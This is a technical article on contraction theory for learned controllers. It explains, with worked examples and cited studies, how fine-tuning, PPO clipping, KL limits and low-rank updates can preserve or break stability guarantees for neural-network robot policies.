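# Contraction guarantees for fine-tuned controllers and large learned policies, and where they stop applying

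## Feedback loops, contraction and fine-tuning

Contraction theory is a branch of control theory that studies systems whose possible motions all converge towards each other, so the effects of the starting point and of any passing disturbance die out. In *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*, Bullo, Coogan and colleagues trace its roots to Banach's fixed-point theorem and to later work by Demidovich, Krasovskii and others. Most control engineers know it through a 1998 paper by Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine. More recently, researchers have applied it to neural-network controllers. Engineers train these controllers on data and often fine-tune them, or train them again, for a new task. Fine-tuning changes the controller, so an earlier stability proof does not automatically cover the new version.

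Kumar and Prakash (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning*, had a seven-joint Franka arm at the Indian Institute of Science hand a stationery organiser to a seated person. The arm first learned a smooth ten-second reach. The researchers then put an obstacle in the way, so the arm had to learn a path around it and a new schedule of stiffness (how hard the arm pulls back towards its path) and damping (how strongly it brakes its own motion). Learning took 50 updates, each based on 12 simulated attempts. A known result guarantees stability as long as damping stays above a fixed multiple of the inertia, and stiffness and damping do not rise too fast relative to the current stiffness.

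With the stability condition enforced on every attempt, the task cost fell and the arm stayed stable throughout. In a comparison run, Kumar and Prakash switched the condition off for the part of the motion after the obstacle. The cost still converged, but the stability condition failed, the path began to oscillate, and the stiffness grew without limit. The cost mainly measured accuracy near the point where the arm rounds the obstacle, which the arm reached before the condition was switched off, so training would have looked successful from the cost curve alone.

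This method learns by reward-weighted random sampling instead of gradients, and its certificate covers an older notion of stability than contraction. The question is still whether a controller known to be stable remains stable after fine-tuning on a new task.

### The loop and how it is trained

The plant is the physical system under control, such as the arm. Its state x is the list of numbers that fixes its future motion, typically positions and velocities. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions; for a neural network with weights θ one writes it as π_θ(x). Plant and policy acting on each other form the closed loop:

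dx/dt = f(x, π_θ(x)),

where f describes how the plant moves under a given action. Stability is a property of this whole equation. The same network can steady one arm and shake a heavier one.

Gradient-based training repeatedly adjusts a policy's weights θ to reduce a loss L(θ), which is low when the policy does well. Each small step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and takes further steps on a new loss.

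Behaviour cloning trains a policy on recordings of an expert, stored as pairs of a state and the action the expert took there. The loss is typically the average squared difference between the expert's action and the policy's. This loss does not include the plant, so training on it gives no information about where the policy's own errors will lead. Supervised fine-tuning of this general kind is currently used on large controllers. *GPC* (2026) describes a pretrained motion controller for simulated characters that its developers fine-tuned on a 20-second recording of a crouched walk and adapted to tasks such as reaching a target or following a joystick. The crouching style carried over into the tasks. The developers also describe the adapted controller as highly robust to pushes, which they observed in experiments rather than proved.

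Reinforcement learning replaces the expert with a reward. The policy acts, the environment returns a score, and training makes well-scored actions more likely. A standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization, or PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in several parallel copies. For each action it estimates the advantage A, meaning how much better things turned out than a separately learned prediction. It then makes several passes of gradient ascent over the same data before collecting more. Reusing data in this way can cause destructively large changes, so PPO limits the incentive for them. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. For each sampled action the objective is

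min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" cuts r off at the two ends of the interval. With ε = 0.2, making a good action more likely pays until it is 1.2 times as likely as before, and further increases pay nothing. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit of any kind.

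Clipping removes the incentive to move too far from the old policy, but it doesn't enforce a limit. Because all states share the same weights, an update that improves the objective in one state can push r well past 1.2 in another. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO as approximating a trust region, which is an explicit cap on how far a new policy may move from the old one. The more important limitation here is that r compares only action probabilities, in states the old policy visited. Clipping therefore discourages large changes in those probabilities without accounting for how the plant responds to changed actions.

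Reward-trained policies are often far from stable. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning has become the de facto method for making humanoid robots walk, but that stability analysis of the resulting policies is lacking. They prove exponential stability for optimal controllers under one family of rewards, but a finite training run may not produce an optimal controller. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, measured the maximal Lyapunov exponent, the long-run exponential rate at which two nearby trajectories separate. A positive value means they diverge, and a contracting closed loop would have a negative one. They trained policies for six simulated walking, running and standing tasks with PPO and with another common algorithm, soft actor-critic, and all twelve average exponents were positive.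 In one humanoid walking task, a difference of 0.0001 in the starting state grew into a substantially different motion. Young and Pugeault attribute this to the reward, which constrained only the height, angle and speed of the torso and left the rest of the state free.

They then fine-tuned the same policies with a reward for staying close to one good reference run. For soft actor-critic on humanoid walking, the exponent fell from 0.19 to 0.0034 and the total reward rose slightly. PPO policies improved less, and on one task they didn't improve at all. So fine-tuning can improve stability as well as damage it. But even the lowest average exponent stayed just above zero, and none of these results shows contraction.

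### Stability of a point and convergence of trajectories

Lyapunov's classical notion of stability concerns a single target, in the simplest case a resting point. One looks for a function V(x), a kind of generalised energy, that is zero at the point, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every trajectory. If V decreases at a rate proportional to its value and is comparable to the squared distance from the point, the system returns to it exponentially fast.

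Contraction, in the sense of Lohmiller and Slotine, compares trajectories with one another. A system contracts if there are constants C and λ > 0 such that any two of its trajectories satisfy

‖x₁(t) − x₂(t)‖ ≤ C·e^(−λt)·‖x₁(0) − x₂(0)‖.

*Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine, 2021) gives an example of a stable system that does not contract in Euclidean distance, and another of a contracting system with no equilibrium. The first system is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ − x₁². If V is half the squared distance from the origin, the cross terms in dV/dt cancel, so V decays exponentially at rate 2 and every trajectory converges to the origin. Yet near the point (0, 3), a small difference in x₁ between two trajectories grows at rate x₂ − 1 = 2, so the trajectories separate before they converge. The second system is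 dx/dt = −x + eᵗ. All its solutions go to infinity, but any two of them approach each other at rate 1.

For a robot that must follow changing references, contraction is more useful than stability around a single equilibrium. A Lyapunov function for hovering proves that a drone returns to its hover, but it doesn't cover a flight around a building, and each new route needs its own proof. Suppose instead that the closed loop contracts for any reference signal the operator supplies, and that it can produce the desired route under one of those signals. Every other trajectory under that signal then converges to the route, so the same proof covers all such routes. This suits robotics software, where one layer usually plans a path and a lower layer tracks it.

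*Control Contraction Metrics* (Manchester and Slotine, 2015) gives an example in which being able to stabilize one point does not guarantee that other targets can be reached. The system has two coordinates, one input u, and four resting points when u is zero. A simple feedback law brings every starting state to the origin exponentially fast. But the input acts only on the first coordinate, and a state with x₂ = 0 keeps x₂ = 0 whatever the input does, so no controller can take it to the resting points at (3, √3) and (3, −√3).

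The distinction disappears for linear systems, because the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as a single trajectory without external input. The idealised tracking error of the Franka arm follows such a linear equation, but most closed loops containing a neural network are nonlinear.

### The matrix condition

Checking every pair of trajectories one by one is impossible. Contraction theory replaces that task with a condition at each state. Take two trajectories separated by an infinitesimal displacement δ. To first order the displacement evolves as dδ/dt = Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of the closed loop, the matrix of partial derivatives of dx/dt with respect to x. Now measure the squared length of δ as δᵀMδ. The matrix M, called the metric, is symmetric and positive definite, meaning that every nonzero displacement gets a positive length. It may vary with the state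 and with time. Differentiating the squared length gives δᵀ(JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ)δ, and for the length to shrink at rate λ this must be at most −2λ·δᵀMδ. The requirement for all δ at once is

JᵀM + MJ + Ṁ + 2λM ⪯ 0,

where "⪯ 0" means negative semidefinite: no displacement makes the expression positive.

The terms JᵀM + MJ give the change in squared length caused by the flow pulling neighbouring states together or apart. The term Ṁ is the rate at which the metric changes along the trajectory; without it, a change of measuring scale could be mistaken for convergence. The term 2λM sets the required convergence rate, with a factor of 2 because the condition concerns squared length. Adding up infinitesimal lengths along a curve between any two states extends the result from neighbouring states to trajectories that start far apart. This requires the condition to hold everywhere, or at least throughout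 a region that contains the connecting curves and that the trajectories never leave. Tsukamoto and colleagues write α for the rate λ, and Bullo and colleagues write c.

Relating the metric to ordinary distance also requires positive numbers m₁ and m₂ such that all eigenvalues of M lie between them at every state and time. The constant C in the definition of contraction can then be √(m₂/m₁). This overshoot factor limits how much ordinary distance can grow before the exponential decay reduces it.

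A two-dimensional example shows why the metric matters. Let J be constant with rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1). Each coordinate decays by itself at rate 1, but the second feeds into the first with a gain of 4. In ordinary distance, M is the identity, and the test uses the symmetric part of J, the average of J and its transpose, which has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1). Its eigenvalues are 1 and −3. Because one eigenvalue is positive, some displacements grow at first, and contraction fails in this metric. Two trajectories that start apart along the diagonal separate until their distance is about 1.4 times its initial value, and then converge.

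Now take M = diag(1, 16), which counts a difference in the second coordinate four times as heavily. Then JᵀM + MJ has rows (−2, 4) and (4, −32). M is constant, so Ṁ is zero. Adding 2λM with λ = 0.5 gives rows (−1, 4) and (4, −16). This matrix has determinant zero and a negative trace, so it is negative semidefinite, and the condition holds with no margin. The system contracts at rate 0.5 with overshoot factor √16 = 4. The system is the same in both calculations, but the heavier weight on the second coordinate now accounts in advance for the growth that a difference there will cause in the first.

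Tsukamoto and colleagues also give a converse, that some metric satisfies the condition whenever trajectories converge exponentially in the sense above. So if a search finds no metric, the system may not contract, or the search may have covered too small a family of matrices.

For a neural network policy, the Jacobian is J = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)(∂π_θ/∂x), where u is the action. Fine-tuning changes the last factor, which is the slope of the policy. Two policies can choose almost the same action in every state and still have very different slopes, so a fine-tuned policy can violate the matrix condition even if its actions stay close to those of the original.

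### What contraction gives under disturbance

Real plants meet wind, friction and modelling error. Suppose an extra term of size at most d acts on the right-hand side of the closed-loop equation. In the contraction metric the distance between the disturbed and the undisturbed trajectory shrinks at rate λ, while the disturbance keeps adding to it. The two effects balance, and Tsukamoto and colleagues derive that the eventual error is at most

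overshoot factor × d / λ.

The effect of the initial separation decays as e^(−λt), and the disturbed trajectory ends up inside a tube of this radius around the undisturbed one. For the example above, a disturbance of size 0.1 gives an error of at most 4 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.8. This bound is conservative. A constant push of size 0.1 in the worst direction displaces this system by about 0.42.

A faster certified rate can also make the error bound worse. With M = diag(1, m), the example has rate 1 − 2/√m and overshoot factor √m. Raising m from 16 to 100 improves the rate from 0.5 to 0.8, but it also raises the overshoot factor from 4 to 10, and the error bound worsens from 8d to 12.5d. Lowering m to 9 gives a bound of 9d, and m = 16 gives the smallest bound in this family.

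A similar bound applies to systems whose equilibrium shifts as a parameter changes. Bullo and colleagues find that the eventual tracking error is at most proportional to the parameter's speed divided by the square of the contraction rate. With the other constants fixed, doubling the contraction rate cuts that bound to a quarter.

In *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to imitate a controller that makes the feedback loop contract. They treat the difference between the two controllers' actions as a disturbance, just like an external one, so a bound on the learning error gives a bound on the tracking error. This is the most direct link between contraction and fine-tuning, since a fine-tuned controller also departs from a controller with known properties. The argument requires a bound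 on that departure over all the relevant states.

### When a contracting controller exists

So far we have taken the policy as given and asked whether the loop contracts. A designer usually starts with the plant and wants to know whether any policy would make the loop contract. Manchester and Slotine answered this in a 2017 journal paper, using control contraction metrics, for plants of the form dx/dt = f(x, t) + B(x, t)u, where the columns of B are the directions in which the inputs can push the state.

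Their condition requires the strict matrix inequality only for displacements δ with δᵀMB = 0, which are orthogonal to every input direction in the metric M. The inputs cannot shorten these displacements, so the plant must shrink them by itself. A controller can supply the contraction for all other displacements. If a metric with bounded eigenvalues satisfies the condition at every state and input, then, subject to a technical correction described below, a controller exists that makes the plant converge to any trajectory it can follow. The rate is λ and the overshoot factor is √(m₂/m₁), as before. The controller finds the shortest curve, in the metric, from the target state to the current state and adds up small corrections along it. Finding this curve generally requires optimization in real time.

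The search for a control contraction metric is convex, which is a major practical advantage. The condition is linear in the inverse matrix W = M⁻¹, and a solver cannot get stuck in a local optimum that is not global. The search for a control Lyapunov function, the classical tool for designing a controller around one target, is not convex in general, and the set of valid functions may even be disconnected. However, a control contraction metric places stronger requirements on the plant. The system with the unreachable resting points has a control Lyapunov function for the origin, but it cannot have a control contraction metric over the whole plane.

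*An Amendment to "Control Contraction Metrics"* (Manchester and Chaffey, 2017) corrects the original theorem, which fails for the system dx/dt = −x + x²u. This system meets the original condition with ordinary distance as the metric, but the input has no effect at x = 0, so no controller can move the state from there to the valid trajectory x = 1, u = 1. The amended theorem adds a technical requirement that rules out such cases. The requirement holds automatically if the input directions are linearly independent at every state, and also under the stricter version of the condition used in all the original paper's examples. The amended theorem covers many robots with fixed actuators, but the requirement needs checking for a plant whose inputs lose their effect in some configurations.

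A control contraction metric shows that some contracting controller exists. Whether a particular network is such a controller, before or after fine-tuning, depends on the Jacobian of the closed loop with that network.

### Three things that contract

Papers on learned control use "contraction" with different meanings, so their results are easy to confuse. In the sense defined above, the states of the closed loop converge toward each other as physical time passes, so two drones with the same policy and the same reference end up flying the same path.

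Training can also contract, with the network's weights as the state and training time in place of physical time. Tsukamoto and colleagues explain that continuous-time gradient descent contracts exactly when the loss is strongly convex in the chosen metric. Two training runs from different initial weights then converge to the same network, but this does not guarantee that the network will stabilise a plant.

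A third usage concerns policies that generate each action by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. In *Contractive Diffusion Policies*, Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues (2026) add a training penalty that encourages these denoising steps to contract, so that different random seeds lead to similar actions. The robot's state stays fixed throughout the denoising. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) uses the term more loosely for a "distribution contractive" method of fine-tuning pretrained robot policies, and warns that the resulting policies may behave unsafely under distribution shift.

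Contraction of the closed loop, the weights or the denoising steps does not imply contraction of either of the others, because each is a condition on a different Jacobian. For the closed loop, it is the Jacobian of the plant and policy together with respect to the state. For the weights, it is the Jacobian of the training update with respect to the weights, and for denoising, it is the Jacobian of the denoising step with respect to the partially denoised action.

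## How far fine-tuning can change a contracting controller

Suppose a policy π makes the closed loop contract at rate λ, and fine-tuning replaces π with π + Δ. Then Δ(x) is the change in the action at state x, and its Jacobian D(x) = ∂Δ/∂x is the change in the policy's slope. Contraction depends mainly on D, but most limits on fine-tuning constrain Δ, and only at states in the training data.

### The margin

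Take a plant of the form dx/dt = f(x) + Bu, with a constant input matrix B and a constant metric M. Fine-tuning turns the closed-loop Jacobian J into J + BD, which adds 2δᵀMBDδ to the rate of change of a displacement's squared length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this addition is at most 2‖BD‖_M·δᵀMδ. Here ‖BD‖_M is the M-weighted norm, the largest factor by which BD can stretch a displacement when M measures length. The old loop contributed at most −2λ·δᵀMδ, so

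new rate ≥ λ − max ‖B D(x)‖_M,

where the maximum runs over every state in the region where the old condition held. If the right-hand side is positive, the new loop contracts there with the same metric and the same overshoot factor. In ordinary norms, it is enough that ‖D‖ stays below λ / (overshoot factor × ‖B‖). A metric with a large overshoot factor therefore leaves little room for fine-tuning.

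Measuring a change only by its norm counts every change as harmful, although some changes, such as stronger braking, can speed up convergence. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (Davydov, Jafarpour and Bullo, 2021) proves a sharper bound for fixed norms. It uses the one-sided Lipschitz constant of the added term, which is the fastest exponential rate at which that term alone could drive two trajectories apart. If the old loop contracts at rate c and the added term has constant d < c, the new loop contracts at rate c − d. If the added term pulls trajectories together, d is negative and the rate rises.

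The two-dimensional example from the previous section shows the difference between the two tests. Its Jacobian has rows (−1, 4) and (0, −1), and it contracts at rate 0.5 in the metric diag(1, 16). The input drives the second coordinate, and fine-tuning adds a gain g > 0 from the first coordinate to that input. The M-weighted norm of the change is 4g, so the norm test guarantees contraction only for g below 0.125. The one-sided constant is 2g, so the one-sided test guarantees contraction for g below 0.25. This is the true limit, because the eigenvalues of the new loop are −1 ± 2√g and one of them reaches zero at g = 0.25. The loop tolerates a larger gain from the second coordinate to the same input. Both tests guarantee contraction up to a gain of 0.5, and the loop stays stable up to 1.

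If M varies with the state, the size of the action change matters as well as its slope. The new action changes the plant's velocity by BΔ(x), which adds the derivative of M in that direction to the Ṁ term in the matrix condition. If an action of size one can change M by at most a fraction κ per unit of time, an action change of size ε lowers the guaranteed rate by up to κε/2. A large enough constant shift in the action can therefore reduce the guaranteed rate to zero, even though it leaves the slope unchanged. If the input matrix B also varies with the state, the condition gains another term proportional to Δ.

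The same terms appear in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) when a planned action is added to a learned policy. The paper removes these terms by requiring that motion along each input direction leave lengths in the metric unchanged (a Killing field condition), so that the margin depends only on the slope. When the inputs drive only the last few coordinates, through a constant B, a metric that depends only on the other coordinates satisfies this condition.

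### Staying close without contracting

A bound on the change in actions gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose fine-tuning changes the action by at most ε, so that ‖Δ(x)‖ ≤ ε, at every state in a tube around an old trajectory. By the disturbance bound, the new trajectory then stays within overshoot factor × ‖B‖ε / λ of the old one, provided the tube's radius is at least that large. The action bound has to hold throughout the tube because the new policy acts at the states that the new trajectory reaches. Any two new trajectories end up within two tube radii of each other, since each stays within one radius of an old trajectory and the old trajectories converge, but they need not come any closer.

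Tsukamoto and colleagues split the policy error into a constant part, ε₀, and a part that grows as ε₁ times the distance from the target trajectory. The constant part sets the size of the tube around the target. The proportional part lowers the convergence rate by the product of ε₁, the overshoot factor and the plant's sensitivity to its input. If ε₀ is zero and no other disturbance acts, the robot converges to the target exactly. But the result only covers distance to the target, so two trajectories away from it may still separate for a while.

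A plant with one state shows how far apart the two guarantees can be. Let dx/dt = x + u with the policy u = −3x. The closed loop is dx/dt = −2x, which contracts at rate 2. Now suppose fine-tuning adds 0.01·sin(1000x) to the action. No action changes by more than 0.01, but the slope of the policy changes by up to 10, five times the margin. The new loop is

dx/dt = −2x + 0.01·sin(1000x).

The slope at zero is now −2 + 10 = 8, so the resting point there has become unstable. Two stable resting points appear at about ±0.0026. Trajectories that start a millionth above and a millionth below zero settle about 0.0052 apart, so the loop no longer contracts. Every trajectory still ends within 0.01 / 2 = 0.005 of zero, as the disturbance bound guarantees. If x is in metres, the robot comes to rest about 2.6 millimetres from its target, which many tasks would tolerate. Losing contraction matters more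 for later proofs that rely on the contraction rate of 2, such as a bound for the next round of fine-tuning.

Whether the loop still contracts depends on the wave's frequency. Adding 0.01·sin(100x) changes the actions by just as much, but it changes the slope by at most 1, so the loop still contracts at rate 1.

Some control loops contract over a stretch of time as a whole but expand at certain moments within it. For these loops, *Ambient Chain-Relation Reduction in Contracting Controlled Skew-Product Semiflows* (2026) gives separate bounds on how far a change to the controller moves the solution and how much it alters the solution's sensitivity to its starting state. The change in the controller's actions also enters the second bound, because it moves the trajectory to states where the old Jacobian has different values. The bounds grow exponentially with the length of the stretch, so they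 are most useful over short stretches.

### Outside the training data

A fine-tuned policy can also match the original exactly wherever there are data and fail elsewhere. For the same plant, suppose that every state in the fine-tuning data has |x| below 1, and that the new policy is still u = −3x there but outputs zero everywhere else. Its action error and slope error on the data are both zero, and every trajectory that starts inside the interval still converges at rate 2. Outside the interval, the loop is dx/dt = x. Starting from x = 2, the old policy would bring the state to about 0.005 after three units of time, but under the new policy the state grows to about 40.

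A continuous network cannot jump from −3 to zero, but a steep ramp has almost the same effect. If the action rises linearly from −3 to zero between x = 1 and x = 1.1, every trajectory that starts beyond about 1.065 diverges. Test runs from ordinary starting states would not reveal this, and a constant push would have to exceed 2 to carry the state out of the safe interval. Adding a stability penalty at the training states does not rule out the problem either. Davydov (2025) notes in *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* that such penalties typically give no guarantee away from the sampled states.

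### PPO clipping and KL limits

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and many fine-tuning methods penalise or cap it. For a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, shifting the mean by m gives a KL of m² / (2σ²). A KL cap of 0.01 therefore allows the mean to shift by at most √0.02·σ, or about 0.14 standard deviations.

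With σ = 0.1, this permits the mean to shift by 0.014. The added sine wave stays within the limit, since its KL is at most 0.005. PPO's clipping would hardly affect it either, because even where the wave shifts the mean by the full 0.01, more than 95% of the sampled actions have probability ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. In the example with missing data, the KL is zero and every ratio is exactly 1 on the visited states. Both harmful policies therefore satisfy both limits.

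In practice the limits are looser than these numbers suggest. Training usually averages the KL over visited states, so an average of 0.01 also allows a shift of 1.4 standard deviations in 1% of states and none in the rest. If training penalizes the KL instead of capping it, the KL can exceed the intended limit when the gain in reward is large enough. A limit on each update also does not bound the total shift, since a hundred shifts of 0.14 standard deviations in the same direction add up to 14.

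*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes clipping as a constraint on a noisy one-sample estimate of the total variation distance, which is the share of probability that moves between two policies. Suppose PPO samples an action at the old mean and the action turns out badly. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to move the mean away only after the mean has shifted by 0.67 standard deviations. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) proves that even then, under certain conditions, an update can push a probability ratio already outside the clipping range further out.

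A stricter algorithm could fix this. According to *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), ratios that really stayed between 0.5 and 2 would enforce a limit on total variation, but this supports a guarantee only that expected reward does not fall. According to *Ratio-Variance Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), even an explicit KL constraint keeps the ratio near one only over the data distribution. Obtaining a tube would require capping the KL at every state in it. For the scalar plant with σ = 0.1, a cap of 0.01 would then keep the mean policy's trajectories within 0.007 of the old ones. It still wouldn't guarantee contraction, because the sine wave also satisfies the cap.

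### Small steps and low-rank updates

A small learning rate limits how far the weights move in each step, but the effect on the slope depends on the network. Suppose one hidden unit computes sin(1000x) and its output weight is zero. After 20 steps of 0.0001, that weight reaches 0.002 and contraction is lost. After 100 steps, it reaches 0.01 and produces the unstable loop above.

If fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the slope changes by at most the norm of the weight change times the Lipschitz constant of the layers below. In the example that constant is 1,000, which gives the correct limit of 0.002. If earlier layers change too, the bound also depends on the size of the weight matrices and the curvature of the activation functions. In a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through, the slope at a given state can jump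 when a small weight change switches a unit on.

A low-rank update adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, so fine-tuning has few numbers to learn. The rank limits the number of independent directions of change but not their size. In the two-dimensional example, the gain that destabilises the loop is a rank-one change. If a policy has a single action, its last layer has only one row, so any change to that layer has rank one. Given suitable hidden units, a rank-one update can therefore produce both the sine wave and the missing control outside the data. A low rank may still make harmful changes less likely in practice, depending on the training process and the data.

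### What to bound instead, and the cost

Preserving contraction requires bounding BD in the metric at every state the system may reach, including states without data. Capping the new policy's Lipschitz constant does not guarantee contraction in general. The policy u = 3x has the same constant as u = −3x, but it makes the scalar plant diverge at rate 4. The cap is enough when the plant already contracts without control at a rate greater than the product of the cap, ‖B‖ and the overshoot factor.

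A Lipschitz cap does help bound the actions. Away from the training states, the gap between the old and new policies can grow by at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants times the distance to the nearest training state. *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks* (2025) uses both constants to derive a global error bound, then treats the network as the original controller with a bounded input disturbance. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) also uses Lipschitz continuity to certify a prescribed error bound, so that the original controller's guarantees transfer to the network.

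These works concern model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller solves an optimization problem at every step to plan several steps ahead, then applies only the first action. Engineers often train a network to copy such a controller because the network runs faster. The mathematical question is the same as for fine-tuning, since in both cases a new policy differs from one known to be stable. *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* (2026) finds that when the copying error does not vanish, the loop may reach only a neighbourhood of the target. The paper shows that the size of this neighbourhood shrinks in proportion to the error, whereas earlier results showed only that it shrinks with the error's square root.

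Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, computed both kinds of error exactly for networks that control two to four connected oscillating masses. They used mixed-integer optimization, with yes-or-no variables that record which ReLUs are active. If the largest action error is below one threshold, the masses converge to a neighbourhood of rest. If the slope error near rest is also below a second threshold, the masses converge to rest itself, exponentially fast.

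| Neurons | Action error (limit) | Slope error (limit) | Time for both, in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 0.002 (1.52) | 0.17 (0.19) | 22 |
| 42 | 0.007 (1.78) | 0.02 (0.21) | 225 |
| 73 | 0.283 (1) | 1.49 (0.14) | 1,457 |
| 62 | 0.009 (0.72) | 0.04 (0.12) | 868 |
| 62 | 0.007 (0.71) | 0.001 (0.12) | 1,119 |
| 63 | 0.031 (0.47) | 0.8 (0.1) | 3,497 |

All six networks passed the action test, most of them easily, but two failed the slope test. In simulations from 1,000 starting states, even those two performed almost exactly as well as the original controller. So this proof does not cover a network that fails the slope test, but the network may still perform well.

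Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, found the same tests even more restrictive on a simple system in which the input accelerates a mass. The slope test allowed an error of up to 0.0436, but their trained networks generally had slope errors orders of magnitude larger. They then checked directly whether a Lyapunov function decreased under each new policy. This proved asymptotic stability for most of the networks, including small ones that had failed even the action test. Checking the new loop itself can be far less conservative than comparing the new policy with the old one, but it is hard to do for large networks. The time needed to compute the worst action error grew exponentially with the number of layers and neurons, and the stability checks face the same difficulty.

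For some networks, contraction can be rechecked by solving a matrix inequality. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) proposes doing this after training, with the weights held fixed, and accepting the controller only if a solution exists. Otherwise, training resumes with a penalty on the violation. The penalty is a heuristic, but any accepted controller still has a proof of contraction.

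Contraction can also be checked on a grid. *Learning Tube-Certified Control using Robust Contraction Metrics* (Sharma, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2024) shows that the contraction condition holds between grid points if it holds at each grid point by a large enough margin. The required margin is the grid spacing times a Lipschitz constant for the whole condition, and computing that constant requires bounding how fast the policy's slope varies. Sharma and colleagues warn that the result can be very conservative. For the harmless change 0.01·sin(100x), the slope varies by up to 100 per unit of x and the remaining contraction rate is 1, so a grid over the interval from −1 to 1 needs about 200 points. The same spacing in ten dimensions would need about 10²³ points.

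Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid sampling by computing guaranteed ranges for the entries of a contraction matrix over whole boxes of states. Each box needs 2ⁿ matrix checks for n state variables, or 1,024 for their ten-state drone model. They trained and certified a policy and a metric together in 644 seconds on a desktop computer, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. After fine-tuning, an engineer could first repeat the check with the old metric. If it fails, the closed loop with the new policy may still contract in another metric, but finding that metric requires a new search.

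## Learning a controller together with its proof of contraction

Searching for a new metric after each change to a policy is slow, and it fails if the changed policy no longer makes the loop contract in any metric. Training the policy and the metric together avoids this, because each can adapt to the other. The metric is a second neural network that takes a state and outputs the matrix M at that state. Training penalizes both networks wherever the contraction condition fails.

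### From computed metrics to joint training

The earliest neural contraction metrics used a network only for the metric. Tsukamoto and Chung (2020), in *Neural Contraction Metrics for Robust Estimation and Control*, solved a convex optimization problem at many sampled states to find metrics that minimize the bound on tracking error under disturbance. They then trained a network to reproduce these metrics, so that a robot could evaluate the network instead of solving the problem while moving. Tsukamoto and colleagues later derived a tracking guarantee that depends on a bound on the learning error. They justify this bound only empirically, by noting that networks generalize well to data from almost the same distribution as their training set.

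*Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020) trains the policy as well, with a method called C3M. The policy receives the current state x, a reference state x* and a reference action u*, and is built to output exactly u* when x = x*, whatever its weights. The reference is therefore always a possible trajectory of the closed loop, and if the loop contracts, every other trajectory converges to it. A second network outputs a matrix C, which is used to compute the inverse metric W = CᵀC + 0.1·I, so W stays positive definite throughout training.

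Training uses 130,000 random triples (x, x*, u*). The main penalty applies where the left side of the contraction condition is not negative definite. A second penalizes eigenvalues of W above 10, which keeps the overshoot factor near or below 10. Two more penalize violations of Manchester and Slotine's conditions for a control contraction metric. These conditions involve the plant and the metric but not the policy.

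The contraction condition held in nearly 100% of cases with these last two penalties but in only about 1% without them, even though the main penalty already describes contraction. A plausible reason is that an untrained policy does little to guide the metric network, while the extra penalties favour metrics for which some contracting policy exists.

Each penalty depends on a single state and its reference, so training needs no simulated trajectories. It needs a plant model with known derivatives, although part of that model can be a neural network. Sun and colleagues tested C3M on nine simulated systems and found converging controllers for all of them, including two for which PPO failed to find an adequate controller.

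### Guarantees from samples

Researchers call controllers "certified" on very different evidence. The weakest evidence is a penalty that reaches zero on the training samples, which rules out only the violations it tested for. In C3M, the penalty multiplies the matrix by randomly chosen directions instead of computing its eigenvalues, so a zero penalty does not fully prove the condition even at the sampled states. The samples are also sparse. For a drone with nine state variables and three inputs, each sample (x, x*, u*) has 21 dimensions, and a grid of 130,000 points would have fewer than two points per axis.

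A statistical guarantee limits how often a certificate fails on new data. In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) start a system from n random states and look for a certificate whose conditions hold with some margin along all n trajectories. They prove that the probability of a violation anywhere along a new trajectory is at most k/n, up to constants and logarithmic factors, where k is the effective number of parameters in the certificate. The new trajectory's initial state must come from the same distribution, and the dynamics must be the same. Fine-tuning the controller changes the closed-loop dynamics, so the bound no longer applies and the engineer needs new trajectories.

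In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot with a hand-tuned controller recovered from random pushes. A Lyapunov function learned from 50,000 trajectories failed to decrease at some step on at most 1.11% of new trajectories, with 99% confidence. For a contraction metric learned from 4,000 samples on a six-variable system, the corresponding bound was 5.85%. Both bounds are medians over repeated trials. The certificate fails on trajectories with such violations, but they may still converge.

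Boffi and colleagues also convert these probabilities into statements about whole regions, but this requires many more samples. For a Lyapunov function on a ball of radius 1, ruling out violations at every point farther than r from the target takes on the order of k/r²ᵖ trajectories, where p is the number of state variables. With r = 0.1, that is k × 10¹² for six variables and k × 10²⁰ for ten. For contraction metrics, the corresponding theorem also assumes that the system already contracts in some metric, which is usually what needs to be proved after fine-tuning.

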